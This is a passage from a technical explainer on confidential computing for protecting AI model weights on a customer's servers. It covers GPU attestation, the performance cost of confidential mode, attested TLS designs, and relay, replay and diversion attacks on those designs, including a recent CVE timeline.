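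The laboratory already checks the CPU's report itself, and it seems sensible to do the same with the GPU's. The laboratory would still depend on NVIDIA's manifests and revocation answers, but not on the token key.

Many commercial systems use NRAS behind another service. In Intel's composite check, Intel Trust Authority verifies the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and issues one token with both sets of claims. Trustee, a verifier and key broker that a relying party can run itself, also uses NRAS to verify the GPU's evidence. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, an IETF draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), proposes a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

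### Making sure it is the same GPU

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't have to come from the same server. Suppose the server the laboratory is checking contains a GPU that the customer installed with confidential mode switched off, and the customer has a properly configured GPU in another rack. When the laboratory asks for GPU evidence, the customer forwards the nonce to the other rack and returns that GPU's report. The signature, nonce and measurements are correct, but the weights would go to the unprotected GPU.

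Putting both results in one token doesn't prevent this if the customer can supply the GPU evidence separately. The VM needs to collect that evidence itself and commit to it in the CPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does so by embedding NVIDIA's report in the user data of the TDX quote. A whole GPU report is too big for the report data, so the usual solution, according to a primer called *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), is to put a hash there instead. The laboratory could use:

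```
report data = SHA-512(nonce || hash of the VM's public key ||
                      hash of the GPU's evidence)
```

The laboratory receives the GPU's evidence with the CPU's report, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The customer can no longer swap in another GPU report afterwards. However, he controls the PCIe bus, so when the VM requests a report from its GPU, he could still supply one from the other rack.

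The SPDM session can close this last gap. SPDM lets a device sign the key exchange with a certified key, much as a TLS server signs its handshake. If the driver checks that the GPU that signed the report also authenticated the session, the customer can't exploit the gap. Connecting the VM to the unprotected GPU fails, because that GPU can't authenticate as the one in the report. The customer can still forward the whole session to the other rack, but then only the properly configured GPU can decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's kernel driver source is public, so the laboratory can confirm that the version in its image makes this check.

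The system in *Decentralized Compute* also requires a VM to send all its later attestation requests from the same IP address. This may make it harder for a provider to move the VM, but it would add little protection in the customer's own data centre, where the customer assigns the addresses.

### Several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, and GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. Confidential mode on Hopper initially allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA then added a Protected PCIe mode, which gives eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. The switches must also pass attestation.

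Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but leaves traffic between GPUs over NVLink unencrypted to save time. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink data, but says that equipment for decoding it may be hard to get. While the model is running, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, but enough of them might help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. If the server is in the customer's building, the laboratory has good reason to prefer Blackwell, which NVIDIA says can encrypt NVLink across up to eight GPUs.

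For a group of devices, NRAS returns one overall result, plus a separate set of claims for each GPU and switch. A pass for seven GPUs gives no information about an eighth, so the laboratory should count the devices as well as read the overall result.

### Accelerators without their own protection

Some accelerators have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to attach such an accelerator to the CPU's TEE, such as letting only the TEE's processor cores access it or treating the whole VM and its devices as the protected area. They call this approach "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable its debugging features.

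A model owner who trusts the host's staff with the hardware but doesn't trust the host's software might accept this. It is a poor fit for the laboratory, because the customer can open the server and tap the bus. The laboratory also can't tell an accelerator that has no signed report of its own from a device built to imitate it.

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and removed the CPU's TEE. They modified the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator so that the host handles only encrypted weights. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and checks the list of operations for any that the host has inserted to copy the weights out. In their own tests with 2,000-token inputs, this slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028%. The laboratory would have less to trust with this design, but the accelerator's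 maker would have to adopt it.

### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of normal performance. In its own published tests of Qwen3.5-397B on an HGX B300 system, throughput, the number of tokens (pieces of text) produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The tests covered seven levels of load at two input lengths, and throughput reached 98% of normal in only two of the 14 comparisons.

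Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured B200 GPUs under Intel TDX. They ran each test with and without confidential mode on the same machine. On H100s, *Confidential LLM Inference* found a loss of 4–8% that shrank with larger batches and inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200.

| Measured by | GPUs and model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |
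| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1–32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |

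In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic about as fast as it normally does. The delays come from communication, including the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test with the inference program vLLM, the CPU sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands into a CUDA graph removes most of this delay.

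The 34–39% loss has a different cause. The serving program SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A software patch fixes this by moving the copying to a separate worker, and NVIDIA's test also used such a patch. A customer who installs an unpatched version could easily conclude that confidential mode is too slow to be practical.

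No patch removes the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic, which explains why eight GPUs lost more performance than four. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the relative slowdown is larger when the answer is short. Training involves more of this traffic, and Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10–13% on eight GPUs at 16-bit precision.

Loading the weights is much slower too. Encrypted transfers to one GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. Loading 100 GB of weights therefore takes between 10 and 29 seconds instead of 2. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs one model for weeks, but it matters a great deal for one that keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested an H100 that swapped models in and out and found that throughput was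 45–70% higher without confidential mode.

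## How is an attestation report tied to one TLS connection?

Suppose the laboratory receives a report signed by a genuine chip. The measurements are right, the GPU evidence matches, and the report data contains the nonce that the laboratory sent a second ago. The report fails only the last check, because nothing in it refers to the TLS connection through which it arrived.

This attestation report proves only that a genuine TEE somewhere is running the approved software. The nonce shows that the report is new, but it doesn't prevent a relay attack, because anyone who receives a nonce can pass it on to another machine. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues point out in *Separate but Together* that an outsider with a stolen TLS private key could carry out the same attack.

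### What a binding needs

The usual solution is to put a value from the connection into the report. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) starts with a value that depends on the session and that nobody can know before the session begins. The server derives a second value from it, the attestation binder, and the hardware signs the binder as part of the report. The client computes the binder from its own side of the connection and checks that it matches the one in the report.

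This only works if the software in the TEE never attests connections other than its own. If the customer could send the VM 64 bytes of his choice and get back a report containing them, he could bind the report to his ordinary server. The code that fills in the report data therefore has to be part of the software that the laboratory measures and approves. The laboratory should also exclude from its image anything else that could request a report, such as a remote login for administrators.

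The TLS software needs to run inside the TEE too. Some designs allow a split deployment, in which the TEE holds the private key for the server's certificate and the rest of the TLS software runs outside. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) warns that its protocol by itself guarantees only that the TEE knows this private key. In a split deployment the traffic keys are in ordinary memory, so the customer could use them to decrypt whatever the laboratory sends.

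Attested TLS designs fall into three groups, depending on when the server produces the evidence:

- Pre-handshake attestation happens before the client connects. The server already has a key pair, so the report can contain a hash of its public key, but there is no connection to refer to yet.
- Intra-handshake attestation happens while the two sides are setting up the connection. The report can cover the messages they have exchanged and the secret they have agreed on.
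- Post-handshake attestation happens once the connection is ready. The report can then contain the connection's exporter value.

### RA-TLS

In 2018, Thomas Knauth and colleagues at Intel published RA-TLS, a pre-handshake design for programs running in Intel's SGX.

1. The software in the TEE generates a TLS key pair and keeps the private key in the TEE's memory.
2. It hashes the public key, puts the hash in the report data, and requests a report.
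3. It creates a certificate for the public key, with the report inside, and signs the certificate with its own private key. This makes it a self-signed certificate, with no certificate authority behind it.
4. When a client connects, the server sends this certificate in the ordinary Certificate message and signs the handshake with the private key.
5. The client takes the report out of the certificate and checks it. It also hashes the public key in the certificate and compares the result with the report data.

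The handshake signature proves that the server has the private key, and the report shows that approved software in a TEE generated the key pair. If that software never releases the private key, the connection must end inside the TEE. Certificates are public, so the customer can copy the certificate onto his ordinary server, but that server can't sign the handshake without the private key.

RA-TLS doesn't change the TLS messages. The server needs code to create the unusual certificate, and the client needs code to verify it in place of the normal certificate check.

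The client's nonce can't be in the report, because the report exists before the client connects. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the binding as periodic, meaning the operator decides how often to replace the key and the report. AMD's and Intel's reports have no timestamp, so the laboratory can't tell from the report how old it is. The customer can't use an old report without the matching private key, but the firmware may have changed since the TEE produced the report.

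A self-signed certificate also gives the laboratory no independent evidence of whose server it has reached. In a variant of RA-TLS, a certificate authority signs the certificate instead. An authority typically takes seconds to minutes to issue a certificate, so connecting is slow if the server uses a new one for every connection. The server must also prove to the authority that it controls the domain name. Weinhold and colleagues point out that an attacker who can copy that proof could get his own certificate.

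### The early-attestation draft

Sheffer and colleagues' draft, usually called "early attestation", puts the attestation report in the handshake next to the server's certificate instead of inside it, so the server can use an ordinary certificate from an ordinary authority. The protocol adds one extension, which is an optional field in TLS messages.

1. The laboratory sends its ClientHello, with an extension that lists the kinds of evidence it can check.
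2. The server replies with its ServerHello. Both sides now have the same two messages.
3. The server's TLS software computes a binder from these messages and the public key in its certificate.
4. The software in the VM checks that it holds the matching private key, puts the binder in the report data, and requests a report.
5. The server sends its certificate chain in the Certificate message, with the report in an extension attached to its own certificate.
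6. The server signs the handshake in CertificateVerify, as in ordinary TLS.
7. The laboratory computes the binder from the hello messages that it sent and received and the public key in the certificate. If this value isn't in the report, or the report fails another check, the laboratory aborts the handshake.

In the August 2026 version of the draft, the server computes its binder in two steps. Here H is the connection's hash function, n is the length of its output, and Expand is short for HKDF-Expand-Label:

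```
base   = Expand(0, "attestation base", H(ClientHello ... ServerHello), n)
binder = Expand(base, "attestation", H(server's public key), n)
```

The 0 is a string of zero bytes where TLS would normally put a secret, so anyone who sees the two hello messages and knows the server's public key can compute the binder. The binder is 32 bytes long with SHA-256 and 48 with SHA-384, so it fits in the 64 bytes of report data. A client that attests itself uses the same formula with its own public key.

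The binder makes a separate nonce unnecessary because the laboratory's ClientHello already contains a fresh random value and key share. The VM could also cover the GPUs by hashing the binder together with the GPU evidence, if the laboratory's verifier does the same.

The binder is meant to stop a relay attack, in which the customer's ordinary server answers the laboratory's ClientHello. If that server sends its own key share, the laboratory's binder covers that share while the VM's binder covers the VM's share, so the binders don't match. If the server passes on the VM's share instead, the binders can match, but the server can't compute the shared secret and so can't read the encrypted traffic.

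The binder doesn't use the exporter value because it doesn't exist until the handshake is over. TLS has an earlier exporter secret, but it depends only on the ClientHello and any key the two sides already shared, so a client could get the same value on two connections by repeating its ClientHello. Once the ServerHello is included, neither side alone can make a binder repeat.

Sheffer and colleagues claim that this protects against relays as effectively as an exporter value would, although they say the protocol still needs formal validation. Other researchers dispute the claim and have published attacks on intra-handshake designs.

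The draft also supports the passport arrangement, in which the verifier signs the attestation result before the new connection exists. The result therefore can't contain that connection's binder, so it can tie the server's key to a TEE but not to the connection. This gives the laboratory another reason to prefer the background check.

The protocol may still change. The working group's list of documents, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, includes a newer version (07), dated 20 September 2026. The group has adopted a document on use cases, but has not adopted this protocol or its main post-handshake rival. Version 04 replaced the function used in the binder formula, so anyone implementing the protocol should check that both ends use the same version.

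### Exporter values and exported authenticators

In the simplest post-handshake design, the laboratory and the server complete an ordinary TLS handshake. The laboratory then sends a nonce through the connection. The server's software derives an exporter value from the connection, hashes it with the nonce, and puts the result in the report data. The laboratory derives the same exporter value and checks the hash. An ordinary server in the middle would have one connection to the laboratory and another to the VM, with a different exporter value for each.

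This design needs no changes to the TLS protocol, and many TLS libraries already let applications derive exporter values. However, the report doesn't include the key in the server's certificate. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller version that includes it.

An exported authenticator, defined in RFC 9261, lets one side of a TLS connection prove after the handshake that it has the private key for another certificate. It consists of Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages, as in a handshake. The TLS library creates and checks these messages, and the application carries them between the two machines. Sardar and colleagues add the attestation evidence to the Certificate message.

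1. The laboratory and the server complete an ordinary handshake. The laboratory doesn't send the model's key yet.
2. The laboratory's program sends an authenticator request. It contains a context value, which includes a nonce, and an empty extension that asks for evidence.
3. The server derives a 32-byte exporter value from the connection, using the label "Attestation" and the context value from the request.
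4. The software in the VM computes the binder and puts it in the report data:

```
exported_value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation",
                              certificate_request_context, 32)
binder         = Hash(public_key || exported_value)
```

5. The server returns an authenticator that contains a certificate for this public key, the report, a signature with the matching private key, and a Finished message.
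6. The laboratory's TLS library checks the certificate, the signature and the Finished message. The laboratory's program then derives the exporter value itself, recomputes the binder, and checks the report.
7. If everything passes, the program sends the key.

The draft also requires the evidence to include a separate hash of the authenticator's public key. Two SHA-256 hashes fill the 64 bytes of report data on AMD's and Intel's chips. Two SHA-384 hashes need 96 bytes, so a connection that uses SHA-384 would need some way to combine them.

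The July version of the draft gives the exporter's label as "Attestation" in one place and "Attestation Binding" in another. Two programs that used different labels would compute different binders and reject each other's genuine reports. The working group lists a newer version from 19 September.

The laboratory's program must wait for the result before it sends the key. The TLS library marks the connection as ready as soon as the handshake ends, so it won't stop the program from sending the key too early. Sheffer and colleagues see this reliance on application code as a reason to put attestation inside TLS, because widely shared libraries tend to be more secure.

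TLS normally lets a client resume an earlier session using a ticket, and sometimes lets it send data in its first message. A resumed connection could therefore carry data before attestation has finished. To prevent this, Sardar and colleagues forbid the server to issue tickets on attested connections and have the client discard any it receives.

Post-handshake attestation has two practical advantages. First, the server can ask the client to identify itself before sending any evidence, whereas in an intra-handshake design any client that connects can read the server's evidence. This would help a customer who doesn't want strangers to know which firmware versions he runs. Second, the laboratory can ask for new evidence later without reconnecting. TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate itself again after the handshake, so the method for doing this is still undecided in the early-attestation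 draft, and one of the options is to open a new connection.

*Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a format for carrying these messages without changing the TLS layer. The TLS library must still be able to create and check exported authenticators.

Alternatively, the client and the TEE can set up a second encrypted channel inside the TLS connection. In HTTPA, the report contains a public key that the TEE generated. The client encrypts a fresh secret to this key, and both sides derive new session keys from the secret. The report doesn't need to be tied to the outer TLS connection, because whoever operates the outer endpoint sees only encrypted data. Encrypting everything twice slows down large transfers, but the delay would be negligible for the laboratory, since it sends only a 32-byte key.

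### TLS+RA

A report that contains only the hash of the server's public key protects the client only while the matching private key stays secret. Such keys have leaked through bugs like Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, disclosed in 2014, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory over the network. TLS+RA, an intra-handshake design that Weinhold and colleagues presented at the USENIX ATC conference in 2025, is meant to let the client trust the report even after the certificate's private key has leaked.

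1. The laboratory's ClientHello includes a nonce and a list of the report formats it can check.
2. The server sends its ServerHello, and both sides compute their shared secret from the key shares.
3. The TLS library in the VM hashes the handshake messages so far together with the shared secret. The result is called the linking hash.
4. The VM puts the linking hash in the report data and sends the report in an extension to its Certificate message.
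5. The server signs the handshake with its certificate's private key, as usual.
6. The laboratory computes the linking hash from its own copy of the messages and the shared secret. It accepts the report only if the two hashes match.

The certificate key and the attestation key each sign a value that depends on the handshake, and neither signature relies on the other key. An attacker who steals the certificate key can impersonate the server to the client. But to relay the real server's report, the attacker has to open a separate connection to that server. The two connections have different shared secrets, so the linking hash in the report doesn't match the client's connection.

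Conversely, an attacker who obtains an attestation key can forge a report, but he can't sign the handshake without the certificate key, assuming he can't also read that key from the TEE's memory. This second layer helps protect the laboratory against outsiders, but not against the customer, who can get a valid certificate for his own domain name.

Weinhold and colleagues include the shared secret because they think a hash of the public messages alone might allow a relay attack. Sheffer and colleagues argue that the messages needn't be secret. The early-attestation draft shares four of its five authors with TLS+RA.

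Most of TLS+RA uses existing OpenSSL functions for adding extensions and checking certificates. But OpenSSL's exporter functions work only after the handshake is complete, so Weinhold and colleagues added one function that computes the linking hash as soon as the shared secret exists. They tested the protocol with AMD SEV-SNP and two kinds of TPM, and in an emulator for Arm's confidential computing technology.

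### TLSLatch

All the designs so far require changes to the application, the TLS library or the certificates. Gu, Chen and colleagues wanted to attest existing services without changing any of these. Their system, TLSLatch, binds the report to the server's key share Y, which anyone can read in the ServerHello:

```
b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))
```

The group is the mathematical group that the two sides chose for their key shares. The role tag marks Y as the server's share, so nobody can present a report about a client's share as a report about the server's. The construction requires both machines to run a program called an agent.

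1. The laboratory's application opens a normal TLS connection. The agent on its machine lets the ClientHello through and holds back everything that the application sends afterwards.
2. The server's TLS library generates its key share and sends the ServerHello.
3. An agent in the confidential VM watches the network traffic and records Y. It also checks which active connection on this machine sent it.
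4. That agent computes b, puts it in the report, and sends the report to the laboratory's agent separately from the TLS messages.
5. The laboratory's agent computes b from the ServerHello that it received and checks the report.
6. If the check succeeds, the agent releases the waiting messages, and the connection continues as normal. Otherwise, it discards them and blocks the connection.

The laboratory's TLS library still checks the certificate and the rest of the handshake. The agents never need the secret behind Y, so they don't need access to the TLS library's memory.

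If the approved TLS library generated that secret in the VM and never releases it from the VM, the customer can't decrypt the connection, even with the certificate's private key. He could replay an old report about an old key share, but he would still need that share's secret.

Gu, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the network and has stolen the certificate's private key. They prove that the attacker's chance of learning a random n-bit secret is at most 2^-n, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible amount. For the laboratory's 32-byte key, the chance of guessing is 1 in 2^256. The proof assumes that the report is genuine, that TLS itself is secure, and that the agent attests only key shares that the TLS software in the VM generated and used.

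The last assumption needs care because a ServerHello that leaves the VM may have been created elsewhere. If the approved image contained a forwarding program, the customer could send his ordinary server's traffic through it, and the agent might attest a key share whose secret is on the ordinary server. The laboratory must therefore make sure that its image contains no such program.

TLSLatch was tested on servers with chips from the Chinese company Hygon, with clients running Linux, Windows and macOS. Its guarantee covers only full handshakes, so users have to turn off session resumption. Its batch mode lets data through immediately and checks many connections together later. The laboratory couldn't use that mode, because it can't take back a key that it has already sent.

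### A relay attack in small numbers

The earlier toy hash, which joins two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97, can show how these designs respond to a relay attack. The key shares are again remainders after division by 23, with g = 5.

The laboratory picks x = 4 and sends the key share 04. The customer's ordinary server picks 3 and answers with 10, so these two share the secret 18. The ordinary server also connects to the confidential VM, picking 6 and sending 08. The VM picks 7 and answers with 17, so the ordinary server and the VM share the secret 12. Let the hash of the VM's public key be 52.

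To keep the example short, each hello message contains only a key share. On the laboratory's side, the key shares are 04 and 10, and 0410 leaves a remainder of 22. On the VM's side, they are 08 and 17, and 0817 leaves a remainder of 41.

In the early-attestation design, the VM joins 41 to 52, the hash of its public key, to get 4152. Dividing this by 97 leaves a remainder of 78, which goes into the report. The ordinary server passes the report to the laboratory with a certificate for its own public key, whose hash is 60. The laboratory joins 22 and 60 to get 2260, which leaves a remainder of 29. The laboratory rejects the report because it contains 78 instead of 29.

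Suppose the customer has copied the VM's private key. His ordinary server can then use the VM's certificate, so the laboratory calculates with 52 instead of 60. It gets 2252, which leaves a remainder of 21. This still doesn't match 78, because the two connections have different key shares.

The results for the other designs are below. For the exported authenticator, the toy exporter value is the hash of the shared secret joined to the hash of the hello messages. This value is 76 for the laboratory and 77 for the VM.

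| Design | Value in the VM's report | Laboratory expects, if the ordinary server uses its own key | Laboratory expects, if it uses the VM's stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS | 52 | 60, rejected | 52, accepted |
| Early attestation | 78 | 29, rejected | 21, rejected |
| Exported authenticator | 39 | 62, rejected | 38, rejected |
| TLS+RA | 38 | 84, rejected | 84, rejected |
| TLSLatch | 17 | 10, rejected | 10, rejected |

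These results assume that the VM's software puts only values from its own connections in its reports. If the customer could get the software to sign the number 21, the laboratory would accept the stolen key in the early-attestation design too.

RA-TLS is the only design in the table that fails when the private key leaks. A leak may matter less once the weights have arrived, because a bug that exposes the key could also expose the weights. It matters more before then, or if the server keeps using one key for a long time. The laboratory can reduce the risk by having the VM generate a new key each time it starts.

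### Choosing a design

A post-handshake design seems the best fit for the laboratory. The laboratory writes both the program that releases the key and the software in the VM, so it can change either end, and a brief delay to the one short message it has to protect does no harm. It could use an exporter value with its existing TLS library, and add exported authenticators if it also wants to tie the report to the certificate's key.

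A company with many existing applications would have more reason to use TLSLatch, because rewriting them all would be expensive. If TLS libraries adopted early attestation, the company could also use that to avoid most of the rewriting, since its applications would need only new settings.

| Design | What the report is bound to | When the client learns the result | What code must change |
|---|---|---|---|
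| RA-TLS | The server's public key | During the handshake, from a report made earlier | Certificate creation on the server and certificate checking on the client |
| Early attestation | The hello messages and the server's public key | During the handshake | The TLS library at both ends |
| Exporter value alone | The finished connection | After the handshake, before the client sends data | The application at both ends |
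| Exported authenticator | The finished connection and the authenticator's public key | After the handshake, before the client sends data | The application at both ends, and any TLS library without support for authenticators |
| TLS+RA | The hello messages and the shared secret | During the handshake | The application at both ends, and one new function in OpenSSL |
| TLSLatch | The server's key share | Before the client's Finished message leaves its machine | No existing code, but both machines need an agent |

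## Can a genuine report be made to vouch for the wrong server?

In the relay example with small numbers, the laboratory accepted an RA-TLS report while talking to the customer's ordinary server. The report was genuine and accurate, but the customer had copied the private key it described. Attackers can misuse genuine reports in other ways, and each needs a different defence.

### Replay, relay and diversion

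In a replay attack, the attacker presents an old report. RA-TLS allows this because its report contains no nonce from the client.

1. In March, the confidential VM generates a TLS key pair and requests a report containing the hash of the public key.
2. In April, an attacker copies the private key through a bug in the VM's software. The customer then installs a corrected version, which generates a new key pair.
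3. In May, the laboratory connects. The attacker intercepts the connection, presents the March report and signs the handshake with the copied key.
4. The laboratory hasn't yet withdrawn its approval of the March software, so it sends the key to the weights.

The attacker needs the old report, the matching private key and control of the network route to the server. A nonce in the report data prevents the attack, because the March VM no longer exists and can't sign a new value.

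In a relay attack, the report is new but comes from a different machine. The following version works even if the report contains both a nonce and the hash of the server's public key.

1. The laboratory connects and sends a nonce. The attacker's server receives it.
2. The attacker opens his own connection to the confidential VM and sends the same nonce.
3. The VM returns a new report containing the nonce and the hash of its public key.
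4. The attacker passes the report to the laboratory along with the VM's certificate, and signs the handshake with a stolen copy of the VM's private key.
5. The laboratory sends the key to the weights. The attacker reads it and forwards it to the VM, so the model starts normally and nobody notices.

Here the attacker needs the VM's private key and control of the route. He doesn't need special access to the VM during the attack, because it answers him as it would any other client. If the report contained only the nonce, he wouldn't need the private key either.

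In a diversion attack, the laboratory reaches a real TEE running the approved software, but on the wrong machine.

1. The laboratory tries to connect to the customer's server. The attacker changes the route so that the connection reaches a confidential VM in another building.
2. That VM runs the same image. It produces a new report, correctly tied to this connection.
3. The laboratory finds a genuine chip, the right measurement and the right binding, so it sends the key.

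The attacker must control the route and another TEE running the same image, but doesn't need a stolen TLS key. If the laboratory gives one image to ten customers, each of them has such a machine. As long as the other TEE is intact, the attacker gains a working copy of the model on hardware he controls, but can't read the weights. If he has broken that chip's protection, he can read them too.

### The analysis of diversion

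ProVerif is a program that checks security protocols. It takes a formal description of a protocol and assumes an attacker who can read, change and send any message on the network. It tries to find an attack or to prove that none exists within that description.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, formally analyzed Intel's RA-TLS and an earlier IETF proposal, TLS-a, which adds a nonce. In both protocols, the server sends its evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client learns what the server is running but not whose server it is. Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker can redirect such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

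This makes one compromised chip much more dangerous. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that a single compromised TEE could break the security of all attested TLS connections. More precisely, the threat is to every client that would accept that chip's reports and doesn't check the server's identity separately. An attacker could buy one server, take as long as needed to extract its attestation key, and then use the key against laboratories that have never dealt with the attacker.

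The usual defence, which Sheffer and colleagues recommend for most applications, is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence. An outsider who diverts the connection then also needs a certificate for the customer's domain name. But this doesn't protect the laboratory from the customer, who can legitimately get that certificate and install it on any machine, so the laboratory also has to check that the chip is one it has approved.

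Moving attestation to after the handshake doesn't prevent diversion by itself. An exporter value shows that the report and the connection belong to the same machine, which is also true in a diversion attack.

### Seven bindings against a relay

A second analysis, *Intra-handshake.fail* by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, was accepted for the ESORICS security conference in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues summarise it in their *Considered Harmful* draft. The three researchers started from a version of the protocol that already prevents diversion, so any attack they found would be separate from diversion. They modelled ordinary TLS 1.3 handshakes, in which only the server authenticates itself.

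They tested whether the VM that produced the evidence must share certain keys with the client that accepts it. There were three such goals, one for each of these values:

```
shared secret    = g^xy
handshake key    = f(g^xy, messages up to ServerHello)
application key  = f(g^xy, messages up to the server's Finished)
```

The handshake and application keys here are the ones the client encrypts with. The handshake key protects only the client's Finished message, as Sardar (2026) explained to SEAT, the IETF working group on attested TLS. The application key protects whatever the client sends afterwards, which in the laboratory's case is the key to the weights.

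The seven bindings differ in what goes into the report data. They use the random value from the client's ClientHello, a separate attestation nonce, the early exporter value, the server's public key, or some combination of these. Sardar and colleagues report that all seven are insecure.

The reason is easiest to see when the report contains a hash of the nonce and the public key together, as it did in several real products. With the toy hash from before, suppose the nonce is 33 and the hash of the VM's public key is 52. Joining them gives 3352, which leaves a remainder of 54 after division by 97, so the VM's report contains 54. If the customer's ordinary server uses its own key, whose hash is 60, the laboratory computes the remainder of 3360, which is 62, and rejects the report. If the ordinary server uses the VM's stolen key, the laboratory gets 54 and accepts. It accepts even though its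 connection has the shared secret 18 and the VM's connection has 12, because the report doesn't depend on either secret.

The table below shows what happens when the same attempt is made against each binding, assuming the customer controls the route and has a valid certificate for his own domain name. The last two rows cover newer or alternative bindings that were not among the seven.

| Value in the report | Customer uses his own TLS key | Customer has stolen the VM's TLS key |
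|---|---|---|
| Client's random value | Accepted | Accepted |
| Attestation nonce | Accepted | Accepted |
| Early exporter | Accepted if he can see the report outside the TLS connection | The same |
| Server's public key | Rejected | Accepted |
| Nonce and early exporter | Accepted if he can see the report outside the TLS connection | The same |
| Nonce and public key | Rejected | Accepted |
| Nonce, early exporter and public key | Rejected | Accepted if he can see the report outside the TLS connection |
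| Both hello messages and public key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Shared secret, or exporter value of the finished connection | Rejected | Rejected |

Without a key from an earlier session, the early exporter depends only on the ClientHello, so the customer can make the VM compute the right value by sending it an exact copy of the laboratory's ClientHello. He can't decrypt the VM's reply to get the report, because he doesn't know the secret for the laboratory's key share. But he may see the report another way. On Intel's machines, for example, the VM gets its quote with help from a service on the host. Reports were never meant to be secret, so a protocol shouldn't rely on hiding them from the customer.

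Sardar and colleagues conclude that intra-handshake attestation alone may be unable to tie evidence to the application key. Their proposed fix, which changes the CertificateVerify message, ties the evidence only to the handshake key. They published their ProVerif models so that others can check the results, but kept their exploit code private.

### CVE-2026-33697

A formal security notice in March 2026 described the relay attack in Cocos AI, open-source software for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the CVE catalogue of publicly known flaws, and it scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity on the CVSS scale. Version 0.8.2 of Cocos AI put the client's nonce and the server's public key in the report.

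According to the CVE's title, the attacker must have extracted the "ephemeral TLS keys". These are the key pairs that a VM generates for itself to sign handshakes. They are different from the secrets behind the key shares, which last for only one connection.

An attacker who can freely read a VM's memory has little need for a relay, since he can wait for the weights to arrive and copy them. The attack matters more when the leak is narrower. For example, a bug might reveal the TLS key but be fixed by an update before the laboratory connects. The attacker could also work out the key without reading any memory, if the software chose it badly. Sardar and colleagues mention copied random-number state and CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Affected chips could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and some cryptographic libraries can use those numbers to generate keys.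 A key can therefore become known without any failure of the VM's memory protection, although this doesn't show that anybody has broken a particular attested TLS product in this way.

Heartbleed also scored 7.5, according to the draft. I think the comparison makes the new flaw look more serious than it is, because Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory directly, whereas this relay attack needs a key that some other flaw has already exposed.

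Vendors have nevertheless taken it seriously. The dates below come from the researchers' own timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 27 February 2026 | The vendor announces it publicly |
| 23–26 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory, and the CVE follows |
| 22–23 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable implementation goes into an archive, and the authors of the TLS-a draft withdraw it |
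| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast |
| 3–4 September 2026 | Privasys publishes five advisories and moves two of its code bases to post-handshake attestation |

Cocos AI has shared a plan to make the same move, according to slides that Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) presented in March. They also say that Contrast and Meta's AI service remain vulnerable. I would treat that claim with some care until the companies have responded or someone else has tested their current versions.

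### Protocol flaws and verifier bugs

The *Considered Harmful* draft counts 14 published entries against intra-handshake attestation in the broad sense. The lowest score is 6.3, and the highest is between 9 and 10. The people who discovered the faults made this count, and it includes several kinds of fault.

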